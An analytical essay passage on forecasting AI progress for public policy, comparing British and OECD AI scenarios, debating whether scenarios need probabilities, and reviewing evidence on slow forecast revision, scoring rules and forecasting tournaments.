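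Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours takes about 7.5 doublings, which is one every three months over 23 months, or one every four to five months over 35. The office's evidence annex, however, cites a doubling time of about seven months, from METR's longer series since 2019. At that rate, 4 minutes in March 2024 would have become only about 40 minutes by February 2026. The scenarios do not depend on this arithmetic, since the office used several kinds of evidence and did not extrapolate from one benchmark. But a department that took its planning rate from the annex would expect much slower progress than one that relied on the introduction to the same document.

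### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD published a simpler set of scenarios in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs et al., 2026) varies only the pace of progress and describes four outcomes: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. It uses evidence up to October 2025 and measures progress with the OECD's capability indicators, whose ratings describe the systems of late 2024.

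The last three correspond roughly to the British groups. Progress is slower in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates in Take-Off. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the British office cites the OECD paper and thanks Hamish Hobbs among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on its own scenarios.

The OECD's trajectories vary only the pace of AI progress, which makes them easier to compare with measurements but leaves out much of what a ministry needs to know. Two other scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, have the same capability score and nearly identical descriptions of the technology. In one, British unemployment is stable and wages grow, while in the other, unemployment rises to recession levels because firms use AI mainly to replace people and most of the profits go abroad. A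 labour ministry that knew only the pace of progress could not tell which of these to prepare for.

The British set has no counterpart to Progress Stalls, in which AI in 2030 can do roughly what it could when Hobbs and colleagues wrote. Measurements from 2026 help to explain why. GPT-5, the best model METR had tested by October 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about three and a half hours on the enlarged task set (2 hours 17 minutes on the older one). The best horizon was about 12 hours by February 2026 and at least 16 by May. A version of Claude Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete both simulated networks in AISI's cyber tests.

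A stall that began in October 2025 is therefore no longer possible, at least for software and cyber security. Progress could still stall in 2027 if chips ran short or the present methods reached a limit, and AI in 2030 would then look much like AI in 2027. Some of the nine abilities that the OECD rates, such as handling objects, may hardly have improved, and time horizons don't measure those. The OECD could keep the Progress Stalls scenario if it moved the starting point forward, but a reader who plans for the published version is preparing for AI weaker than what companies already sell.

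The British office avoided this problem by setting the slowdown later, after 2028, in both of its slow scenarios. No result from 2026 or 2027 can therefore contradict either one. This keeps the scenarios usable for longer, but it also means officials will learn almost nothing about them from watching AI improve over the next two years.

### The case for and against odds

Neither body assigns probabilities to its scenarios. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work and argues that scenarios are for "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know the odds and may not even know the range of outcomes. In its view, more data and calculation can put a number on a risk, but not on the future of AI. A policy that works in all five scenarios is a good one whichever scenario comes closest to what happens.

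The five scenarios are also poorly suited to odds because they are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. The office expects the real future to contain elements of several scenarios and perhaps to move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. In addition, each scenario combines many claims, which makes it improbable as a whole. If a story has six main features, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six is only 12%. A minister who saw "12%" beside Take-Off might ignore it, even though the danger it illustrates could arise in many other ways.

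Critics answer that readers will supply their own odds if scenario writers don't, and will do it badly. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, professional forecasters rated a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union as less likely than a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The combination can't be more likely than the break alone, because it includes the break. The added detail made the story easier to imagine, and scenario writers add the same kind of detail.

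Climate scientists have also argued about whether to give scenarios odds. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of future emissions without assigning probabilities. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist, objected in 2001 that policymakers would then guess the odds themselves. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that social change depends on human choices, and that assigning probabilities would give a false impression of knowledge. Later experience supports Schneider's concern, though it doesn't settle whether assigning probabilities is the right remedy. Many researchers came to treat the highest-emissions pathway in a later set as "business as usual", which Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised in 2020.

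The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 British scenarios for its own planning, and the Government Office for Science presents this as a model for others. The department assumed AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That is defensible if the aim is to test the health service's plans as hard as possible, but slow progress can also make a plan fail. If hospitals trained fewer radiologists because they expected AI to read the scans, Slow Burn would expose the mistake. By dropping both slow scenarios, the department treated them as either improbable or harmless, and it published no estimate that anyone could later check.

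The office also judges likelihood, but separately from the scenarios. In its key findings, it expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI towards 2030. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at that level. Anyone who accepts the finding must think Open Frontier less likely than not, at least in this respect, and it would have been more useful for the office to state this as a numerical probability.

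Another complaint, that nobody can prove a set of scenarios wrong if it has no odds, is only partly true. By publishing the two ends of an axis, the office claims that the plausible outcomes lie between them, and in the first edition that claim proved wrong at the low end of capability. However, outcomes will seldom fall outside a range that runs from slow improvement to machines that outperform experts at nearly every task, so staying within it is weak evidence of foresight.

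### One decision, with odds and without

Suppose the British government has to decide in 2027 whether to create an insurance scheme for people who lose their jobs to AI. It can wait, it can prepare by passing the law and building the payment system without yet funding it, or it can build the whole scheme at once. The figures below are invented. They show costs in billions of pounds, including the harm to workers that the government fails to prevent. "High displacement" covers the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, and "low displacement" covers the other three.

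| | Low displacement | High displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 |
| Prepare | 1 | 8 |
| Build now | 6 | 6 |

An official who refuses to use probabilities can compare options by their regret, which is how much more an option costs in a given future than the best option for that future. Preparing is the robust choice because its maximum regret is 2, compared with 6 for building now and 14 for waiting.

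A forecaster would instead estimate the probability p of high displacement and calculate expected costs. Waiting costs 20p, preparing costs 1 + 7p, and building costs 6 whatever happens. Preparing is cheapest when p is between about 8% and 71%. Hardly anyone could claim to know that p is outside that range, so the two methods agree. On these figures the defenders of scenarios are right, because arguing over whether p is 25% or 40% would waste the official's time.

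Suppose the payment system is harder to build than expected, and preparing costs 3 billion more in either future. Its costs rise to 4 and 11, and its maximum regret to 5. That is still the smallest of the three, so the official would again recommend it. But there is now no value of p at which preparing has the lowest expected cost. Waiting is cheapest when p is below 30%, and building is cheapest when it is above. An official who used only the scenarios would therefore recommend an option that no estimate of p would support, and would not see that the decision depends on whether p is above or below 30%.

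Expected costs don't reflect how much extra a cautious minister might pay to avoid the worst outcomes. The forecaster's answer also depends on an accurate estimate of p. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress in 2022, so an estimate of 25% for job losses in 2030 might easily be on the wrong side of the 30% threshold. Yet even with a poor estimate, the minister could see what the disagreement is about, and experts could then concentrate on whether p exceeds 30%.

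Because the office left new British policy out of its scenarios, p must be the probability of high displacement if the government does nothing new. An ordinary forecast of unemployment in 2030 would include the effects of any new policy, and could be low because forecasters expect the government to introduce a good scheme.

### Forecast questions for each scenario

In their 2020 essay *A Better Crystal Ball*, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with probability forecasts. For each scenario, planners would write short-term questions whose answers would show whether the world was moving towards it. Forecasters would give probabilities for the questions, but not for any scenario as a whole. The Government Office for Science goes some way towards this by advising officials to ask how they would recognise movement towards one future or another and what they would need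 to measure, though it leaves them to write the forecasting questions themselves.

Its narratives contain good material for forecasting questions. According to the office, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now match the best closed models after about three months. In the Transformation Economy scenario, the delay has grown to around 18 months, while in Open Frontier the gap has narrowed significantly. A suitable question would be whether the delay, by a named measure, will exceed nine months at the end of 2027.

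Suppose analysts judge that the delay has a 60% chance of exceeding nine months if the world is heading for something like Transformation Economy, and a 10% chance if it is heading for something like Open Frontier. If the delay does exceed nine months, the odds of Transformation Economy relative to Open Frontier are multiplied by six, and if it doesn't, they fall by more than half. An official who considered only these two futures and began by thinking them equally likely would give Transformation Economy a probability of about 86% after the first result and 31% after the second.

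Some questions cannot distinguish the scenarios in time. The British slowdowns start after 2028, and the most capable systems in Transformation Economy and Take-Off arrive from 2029, so a question about capability that resolves in 2027 could have the same answer in every scenario. Questions about access, security or cooperation are more likely to help, because the scenarios may diverge earlier in these areas. The 60% and the 10% are also judgements. If the analysts who wrote the scenarios also supply these percentages, one misunderstanding can distort both the scenarios and the percentages.

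Questions drawn from the five scenarios also cannot reveal a future that all five leave out, including any that the team removed from the grid by mistake. Planners could address this by also asking about the extremes of the range the scenarios cover. In January 2024, for instance, the office could have asked forecasters how likely it was that the best AI systems would still do no more than respond to prompts in mid-2026. A low probability would have been evidence, well before the scenarios were published, that the bottom of the capability scale was unlikely to last until 2030.

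## Does a forecast go stale without a market? The argument premise by premise

In May 2025 the British government's AI scenarios still described the systems of October 2023, but the Government Office for Science had not lost customers to a better forecaster. A forecast is stale if its author has not updated it despite evidence that should have changed it. A forecast from 2023 may still be the best available if nothing important has happened since. One explanation for stale public forecasts is that public bodies have no market feedback.

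Market feedback has four parts, which can occur separately: a penalty for error, quick resolution, pooled information and the exit of poor forecasters. A maker of AI chips that overestimates demand loses money on unsold stock, and sales figures reveal the error within months. If investors hear that new models need half as many chips, they sell the company's shares, and the falling price alerts its managers before sales drop. If the company keeps misjudging demand, it goes bankrupt or a rival buys it. Its exit improves the average forecast even if nobody learns anything.

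The argument for staleness then runs as follows:

1. Firms that forecast badly soon lose money.
2. The loss makes them revise their forecasts.
3. Public bodies that forecast badly suffer no such loss.
4. Nothing else makes public bodies revise.
5. Their forecasts therefore go stale.

If the third and fourth premises are true and new evidence keeps arriving, the conclusion follows without the first two. The premises about firms matter for the remedy, because without them there is no reason to think a market would do better.

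### What firms learn from their losses

How soon a firm loses money from a wrong forecast depends on what it is forecasting. Unlike a chip maker, a company that starts building a data centre today may wait two years to open it and several more to learn whether it was worth the cost.

Luck also weakens the connection between bad forecasts and losses. Suppose two firms each bet on one yes-or-no question a year, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 50%. After five years there is still a 26% chance that the worse forecaster has the better record, in which case a market that removed the firm with the lower score would remove the better forecaster.

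Firms that sell forecasts have a further problem, because customers may reward something other than accuracy. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, model economic forecasters who all have the same information. Some customers monitor accuracy closely, while others go to whoever did best last time. In the model, forecasters publish different forecasts even though they agree on the probabilities, and those whose pay depends most on publicity publish the forecasts furthest from the consensus.

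For example, suppose twenty forecasters agree that growth next year has a 50% chance of being about 2%, a 25% chance of being about 1% and a 25% chance of being about 3%. Those who turn out to be right share the publicity equally. If all twenty publish 2%, each can expect 2.5% of the publicity. Someone who publishes 3% alone can expect 25%, so forecasters keep switching until ten publish 2%, five publish 1% and five publish 3%. Each can then expect 5%, and half of them have published a number they do not consider the most likely.

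In a 1997 version of the paper, Laster and colleagues reported that the consensus outperformed almost every forecaster. Yet many forecasters regularly deviated from it, by amounts that varied between industries as the model predicted. Overconfidence could also explain why people deviated, but not so easily why the amounts differed between industries.

In a comparable case from weather forecasting, Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel, an American commercial broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers mind unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella they don't need. The National Weather Service, a public agency, was better calibrated.

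The second premise, that losses lead to revision, also has evidence against it. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,000 forecasts of American share returns from financial executives over about ten years. The executives' 80% confidence ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. Predicting the stock market is not their main job and is hard to do well. But they could have learnt to give wider ranges, and they did not, despite a decade of running companies in competitive markets.

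The first two premises are therefore most plausible for a firm whose sales soon show whether its forecasts were right. They are less plausible for firms that sell predictions or make long-term investments, and many commercial forecasts of AI come from such firms.

### When optimism pays

The third premise is right that public bodies escape the losses a firm would suffer from a bad forecast. In budget forecasting their incentives can be even worse, because an error may benefit the government that makes it. A finance ministry that forecasts strong growth also forecasts high tax revenue, so it can put off raising taxes or cutting spending.

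Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared the official forecasts of 33 countries with what happened:

| Average over-optimism | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance (% of GDP) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Economic growth (percentage points) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Forecasts become less accurate over longer horizons, but an unbiased forecaster's errors would roughly cancel out. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. In the United States and the United Kingdom, errors in three-year budget forecasts averaged about 3% of GDP, roughly the size of the actual deficits, which means both governments repeatedly predicted that their deficits would disappear.

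These forecasts were biased, which is different from being stale. A ministry can use this year's data and still add the same optimism as last year. Later work that Frankel describes in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* shows that most euro countries whose deficits exceeded 3% of GDP, the limit in the European Union's budget rules, forecast every year until the crisis of 2010 that their deficits would fall below it. These governments had new evidence each year but also had an incentive to discount it.

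The direction of the bias can change with the incentive. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. In AI policy, a ministry that promotes the technology has a motive to forecast large productivity gains, as does an agency seeking a security budget to forecast severe attacks.

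Comparisons of official and private forecasts give mixed results. Frankel cites one study in which Japan's official growth forecasts, made 16 months ahead, were 0.7 percentage points too high and significantly less accurate than private ones. But studies of American official growth forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s generally found them unbiased and as accurate as private ones.

Chile's government forecasts showed no optimistic bias, which Frankel attributes to institutions created in 2000 to protect them from political pressure. One country is weak evidence, and high copper prices may have raised Chile's growth above what an unbiased forecaster would have expected. But Chile's government had no more competitors than the other governments did, so the absence of a market cannot by itself explain the others' optimism.

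### Good forecasts without competitors

Two kinds of public body have forecast well without the threat of losing customers, and both are counterexamples to the fourth premise.

Staff at the US Federal Reserve forecast inflation to inform its decisions on interest rates. Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared these forecasts with commercial ones and found that the Federal Reserve had considerable information about inflation that commercial forecasters lacked. Commercial forecasters changed their predictions after the Federal Reserve changed interest rates, because its decisions revealed some of that information.

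That advantage later shrank. Romer and Romer used data from 1970 to 1991. D'Agostino and Whelan, in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, found that from 1992 to 2001 the Federal Reserve was more accurate than commercial forecasters only about inflation, and only over a very short period ahead. Both also did much worse than before relative to simple benchmark formulas. Inflation had become steadier, so there was less for a skilled forecaster to predict. The smaller lead weakens the case that official forecasts are better, but it is not evidence that they went stale.

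The Federal Reserve has some market feedback. Its staff can see bond prices, which pool many investors' expectations, and they get new inflation figures every month. But the Fed faces neither the threat of bankruptcy nor a direct financial penalty for a bad forecast. Its record therefore shows that a public body can forecast well without those two pressures, but not that it could do so if it also lacked market prices and monthly data.

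Weather services have an even better record. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet estimated in 2015 that forecasts three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a five-day forecast was as good as a four-day forecast ten years earlier. Satellites and faster computers explain much of this. But forecasters also had to find out which changes to their models helped, and they had new outcomes to check every day.

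A service that publishes a daily chance of rain for 100 towns gets 36,500 outcomes a year. Neighbouring towns share the same weather, so suppose only a tenth of those outcomes are independent. A ministry that made five AI forecasts a year would still need more than 700 years to collect the same 3,650. National weather services also compare their scores with one another, so they have rivals even though they don't compete for sales. Technology companies have recently introduced competing AI weather models, but weather forecasts began improving decades earlier.

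### A test for slow revision

If something other than a market can make public bodies revise their forecasts, whether a particular body's forecasts go stale is an empirical question that its published revisions can help answer. Suppose an institute raises a forecast in January because of a test result. If it has fully accounted for that result, its next revision will depend only on what it learns in February, which could move the forecast either way. But if the institute's increases tend to be followed by further increases, it could have made part of those later changes sooner.

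Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, made this idea into a statistical test. He calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. Let Fₜ be the forecast that a body makes in period t of one fixed future quantity, so that its revision is rₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁. Efficiency then requires that

corr(rₜ, rₜ₋₁) = 0

Suppose the institute is forecasting the length of cyber task that AI will complete half the time at the end of 2027. Its forecast is eight hours when evidence arrives that justifies 16. An efficient institute would change the forecast to 16 hours immediately. A slow one might close half of the remaining gap each quarter:

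| Quarter | Forecast | Revision | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 hours | +4 | 4 |
| 2 | 14 hours | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 hours | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 15.5 hours | +0.5 | 0.5 |

Anyone who saw the first revision and knew the institute's habits could predict the rest. In practice, more news arrives every quarter and makes the pattern harder to see, but over a long series the correlation between successive revisions would still be 0.5. If an institute closes a share k of the gap each time, the correlation is 1 − k.

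Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko published a related test in 2015 that also uses the outcomes. They asked whether a revision predicts the error that is still to come:

outcome − Fₜ = α + β(Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁) + noise

For an efficient forecaster, β is zero. For the slow institute, it is (1 − k)/k, which equals 1 when k is one half. As the table shows, each hour of upward revision then leaves the forecast one more hour too low. Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a β of about 1.2 for the average inflation forecast of American professional forecasters, which implies that the group closed only about 45% of the gap each quarter.

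Most of those professionals worked for banks, consultancies and other private firms. Nordhaus tested economic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests. The tests are not fully independent, because forecasters react to the same news, but slow revision is clearly common. If it also occurs where market feedback exists, the lack of a market cannot be its only cause.

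According to *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, average forecasts change too little even though individual forecasters change theirs too much. Averaging can cause this when experts have different information. Suppose five experts each learn a different fact that justifies raising a forecast by one hour. If each overreacts and adds 1.5 hours, the average rises by 1.5 hours, but someone who knew all five facts would add five. A ministry that only averages its experts' numbers will make this mistake. It can reduce the problem by having the experts share their evidence before they answer again, as the IDEA protocol does.

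A forecaster can't necessarily use a positive result to improve. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, found that regressions like these often predict poorly outside the data they were fitted to. A forecaster who had used one to correct her forecasts at the time would often have gained nothing.

### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

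The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, is often cited as slow to revise its forecasts. DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018) reported that the agency's 2010 *World Energy Outlook* implied about 85 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide in 2017, but the actual figure was 402. The agency had expected 470 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, and the world had 353.

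The problem persisted through years of revisions. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, discusses a chart of one of the agency's main scenarios in successive outlooks. Each new edition raised the starting point to match the latest installations but then kept annual installations about constant. If installations grow by 30% a year from 10 gigawatts, a forecaster who does this will first predict 10 gigawatts for year five, then raise that prediction each year to 13, 17, 22, 29 and finally 37. All five revisions are upward, and each could be predicted from past growth.

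The agency replied to DW that the outlook contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on actual government policies. This is a serious defence, because a scenario that holds policy fixed should change whenever governments adopt new policies, and repeated upward revisions may mean only that governments kept supporting solar power. The agency still presents its results this way. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) reports that the projection in its title assumes governments carry out the policies they have announced.

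But an analyst can hold policies fixed without assuming that installations stop growing. The German economist Claudia Kemfert told DW that the agency had underestimated how fast the cost of renewable power was falling, and an analyst can project costs without guessing at future laws. Readers also look for a prediction, whatever the scenarios are called. Many people asked which of the 2025 outlook's scenarios was the most likely, according to RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*.

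The defence does not cover the agency's separate report on renewables either, since the IEA calls its projection a "medium-term forecast" in *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* (2025). In May 2021 the agency raised its forecast for the growth of wind and solar by 25% from six months earlier, as Evans (2021) reported in *‘Exceptional new normal’*. By December 2022 it expected 76% more growth in renewables than it had two years before, according to Gabbatiss (2022) in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. The agency attributed the 2022 increase to a wave of new policies, which a forecaster in 2020 could hardly have known about. Some of the upward revisions may therefore have been responses to real surprises. They also ended in 2025, when the agency slightly lowered its forecast for growth to 2030 after policy changes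 in the United States and China.

Commercial forecasters made the same mistake. In 2019 BloombergNEF, a research firm that sells energy forecasts, expected between 124 and 157 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2021. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the firm later raised this to between 160 and 209, and its forecasts had almost always been close to or significantly below the actual growth. BloombergNEF can lose clients in a way the IEA cannot. These forecasts are therefore good evidence that experts underestimate a rapidly growing technology, but weak evidence that the lack of a market is the cause.

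The agency was not bad at forecasting in general. Researchers at LUT University in Finland examined its outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and summarised their study in pv magazine. They found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of solar power were largely too low. The researchers advocate a fully renewable energy system and criticise the agency for not modelling one, so their finding about demand is more credible because it favours the agency. A body can therefore earn a reputation for accuracy on slow-moving quantities and still be unreliable about a fast-moving one.

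### AI forecasts that moved in one direction

Several AI forecasts look like the solar series. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task has moved closer three times in a row. The AI Security Institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks, and later models did better than the new estimate implied. This pattern suggests but does not prove that these forecasters revise too slowly and that the next change will go the same way.

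The evidence doesn't support that yet. If each revision is equally likely to go up or down, three in a row will go the same way one time in four. The chance that n revisions all go the same way is 2¹⁻ⁿ, so it takes six revisions to bring that chance below 5%. Selection weakens the evidence further, because someone who looks at ten unrelated AI forecasts with three revisions each should expect two or three to have moved in only one direction by luck, and will probably remember those.

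Nordhaus's test uses the size of revisions as well as their direction, but it also needs a long series. If a slow body's revisions have a true correlation of 0.5, the test needs about 29 pairs of successive revisions for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. If the correlation is 0.3, it needs about 85. The AI Impacts surveys provide two pairs. The respondents also differed each time, so part of each change may reflect who replied. The AI Security Institute's doubling time is a measure of past growth rather than a forecast of one fixed quantity, so the test doesn't strictly apply to it.

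Forecasts on Metaculus, a platform where people forecast for scores and not mainly for money, show that a run of revisions in one direction can reverse. The platform's median date for the first general AI system moved from the 2050s at the start of 2022 to the early 2030s in 2023, but its dates for general AI moved later in 2025 and 2026. An observer who took the first run as proof that forecasters were revising too slowly, and moved her own date even closer, would have seen them go the other way. She may still turn out to be right, since the question has not resolved.

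Some of a shift to later dates can also occur without any error. Suppose an event has a constant 10% chance of happening each year, which puts the median date 6.6 years away. If two years pass without the event, the median is still 6.6 years away, so the forecast date has moved two years later. Every revision goes in the same direction even though the forecaster has used all the evidence. The date would jump back to the present only if the event happened, so that revision never appears while the question is open. In this example, the effect can explain a delay of one year per year, but a larger delay would mean that forecasters had received discouraging news or changed their minds.

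Probabilities for fixed dates have the same problem. The chance of this event within ten years starts at 65%, but after two years without it, the chance for the remaining eight is 57%. A fair test of slow revision must include questions that resolved early as well as those still open. Otherwise an analyst will mistake the effect of elapsed time for reluctance to revise.

Forecasts of measured quantities avoid this difficulty and provide data faster. If a public body forecast 20 benchmark results for the coming December and updated them all monthly, it would have hundreds of revisions within a year. The revisions would be far from independent, since one strong new model can change every forecast at once. But after a few years the body could at least estimate whether it was changing its forecasts in unnecessarily small steps.

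### The part that public bodies most lack

The four public cases differ in which parts of market feedback they have:

| | Penalty for error | Resolution | Pooled information | Exit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Weak, and optimism can pay | One to three years | Some | None | Too optimistic on average |
| Solar power | Weak | Years | Some | None | Too low for years |
| Inflation | Weak | Monthly data | Strong | None | Better than commercial forecasts until 1991 |
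| Weather | Weak | Daily | Strong, through shared observations | None | Steady improvement |

Penalties are weak and exit is absent in every row, so neither can explain why inflation and weather forecasters did better. Quick resolution and pooled information can explain it, but four cases are too few to separate these two causes or to rule out others, such as political motives and how hard each subject is to predict. Quick resolution is also not enough on its own, since budget forecasters get an outcome every year and many still repeat their errors.

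Markets pool only some of the information that public bodies need to forecast AI. Share prices reflect what investors think of AI companies, but they combine views about technology, competition and interest rates, so a minister cannot use them to work out the chance that AI will be able to attack a hospital network unaided. Developers may also withhold their most relevant evidence from both investors and governments.

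The lack of quick resolution probably matters more, because the other three parts depend on it. Nobody can penalise an error or remove a poor forecaster before knowing who was wrong. Traders also have little reason to correct the price of a contract that pays out in 2040, so even a prediction market that a government ran among its own officials would be limited. Scores on a new benchmark may arrive within months, but a ministry deciding on unemployment insurance or biosecurity needs to know about outcomes that may take ten years to appear, or that its own policy may prevent. In the meantime, it can ask its forecasters about earlier events on which those outcomes depend, such as how many firms will stop hiring junior staff next year, and keep a record of the answers.

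## Scoring and tournaments as a substitute for the market

A ministry that records its forecasts also needs a way to grade them. Scoring can penalize errors that don't affect the ministry's budget, but only if forecasters cannot improve their scores by exaggerating or by waiting until the answer is obvious.

### A score that rewards honesty and early revision

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

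Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an analyst believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says so, she scores 0.09 when it happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.21. If she says 100% to sound decisive, her expected score worsens to 0.30. In general, when the true probability is q, the expected score is

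q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which is the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term penalizes misstating the probability and is zero only when p equals q.

The absolute difference between forecast and outcome, |p − o|, is easier to understand but isn't a proper scoring rule. The same analyst would expect an error of 0.42 if she answered 70% but 0.30 if she answered 100%, so a ministry that graded its staff this way would teach them to overstate their confidence.

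Tournaments usually score the forecast that stands on each day and average the results over the life of the question, to discourage waiting. If a question is open for 100 days and resolves yes, a forecast of 20% scores 0.64 a day and a forecast of 80% scores 0.04. A forecaster who moves from 20% to 80% after 10 days gets (10 × 0.64 + 90 × 0.04) / 100 = 0.10, while one who makes the same move after 50 days gets 0.34.

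If the event doesn't happen, the early mover scores worse, at 0.58 against 0.34. But if the evidence on day 10 justified 80%, the event will happen four times in five, and moving at once improves the expected score by about 0.14. Under the same rule, moving as quickly on a rumour worsens the expected score.

A leaderboard can undo some of the benefit of scoring. If a prize goes to the best score on a single question, forecasters have the same reason to exaggerate as economic forecasters who seek publicity. Over hundreds of questions, exaggeration hurts forecasters more than it helps them, but a season of a dozen AI questions may be too short for that to happen.

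### What the tournaments found

The largest test of these ideas was a competition run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Its Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme ran from 2010 to 2015 (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*). Teams of researchers collected probabilities for world events from volunteers and competed to combine them into the most accurate forecast.

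The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* summarises the project's own account, which covers four years, 500 questions and over a million forecasts. The project's best forecasts were 35 to 72% more accurate than those of the four rival teams, and about 34% more accurate than a prediction market in which American intelligence analysts traded with access to classified information.

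The project trained its forecasters and put some of them in teams. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that training of less than an hour improved accuracy by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained control group. When combining forecasts, the project gave more weight to recent ones and to forecasters with the best records, then pushed the combined probability away from 50%. This last step corrects for averages that stay too close to 50% when forecasters hold different evidence. One common formula, p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), turns 70% into 84%.

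Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin pointed out in 2022 that a prediction market made up of the project's own volunteers did only about as well as the intelligence analysts' market. Much of the 34% therefore seems to come from the way the project combined forecasts. A ministry may be able to improve its forecasts by changing how it combines them, which costs less than replacing its staff.

In a study published in 2017, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market or a prediction poll and collected their forecasts on 261 events. Market participants traded contracts, with the price serving as the forecast, while poll participants stated probabilities and received Brier scores. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll answers. But team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers weighted and adjusted the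 answers. The team polls' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions, when a government would most like to have a forecast.

*Crowd Prediction Systems*, a later paper from the same line of research, compared a market where traders need someone to take the other side with one where a program always offers a price. With over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, the second kind was more accurate. This matters to an agency with 30 forecasters, where nobody may want to trade on an obscure question about AI chips. The researchers also found that small groups of proven forecasters beat larger ordinary crowds, while markets and team polls were statistically tied. An agency may therefore gain more from choosing its forecasters well than from choosing between a market and a poll.

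Atanasov and colleagues (2020) studied how forecasters revise their estimates, using over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. The least accurate tended to confirm their first answer or to change it rarely and by a lot. Frequent small updates can still pass Nordhaus's test, which treats a run of small revisions in one direction as a sign of slowness. A forecaster who reads the news every day mostly finds small pieces of evidence, some pointing up and some down, so her revisions need not all go the same way. The finding is also largely a correlation, so a ministry that required its analysts to update their forecasts daily would not necessarily get better ones.

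Most of these questions concerned geopolitics and resolved within about a year. For AI, one useful exercise is a public survey that asked people to predict benchmark scores, company revenue and public opinion for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The respondents chose to take part and probably follow AI closely, so they don't represent experts in general. Still, they learnt within a year that predicting faster change across the board would have improved the revenue forecast but left the other two the same or made them worse.

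### A market against written reports

The analysts' market in these comparisons was the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which started in 2010 on a classified network. Its traders used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) tested it against the prose reports in which intelligence agencies normally make forecasts.

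Researchers took 41 reports that the agencies considered among their best, turned statements in them into 99 questions and posted the questions on the market. Because the reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out" rather than numerical probabilities, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each report implied. On average, these estimates were 0.416 away from the outcome, while the market's prices were 0.302 away.

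The market had newer information, because its traders saw the questions 13 to 237 days after the reports appeared, but this explains at most part of its lead. Stastny and Lehner found that when the readers adjusted their estimates for recent events, their error fell only to 0.394. The market's lead was also largest for the questions posted soonest after the reports.

The psychologist David Mandel raised a more serious objection. He doubted that the readers could put aside their own probabilities for each event, which they had stated before reading the report. Their own forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the ones they attributed to the reports. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also attributed more accurate forecasts to the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. If he is right, the study mostly compared the market with five people rather than with the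 reports. These people's own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's.
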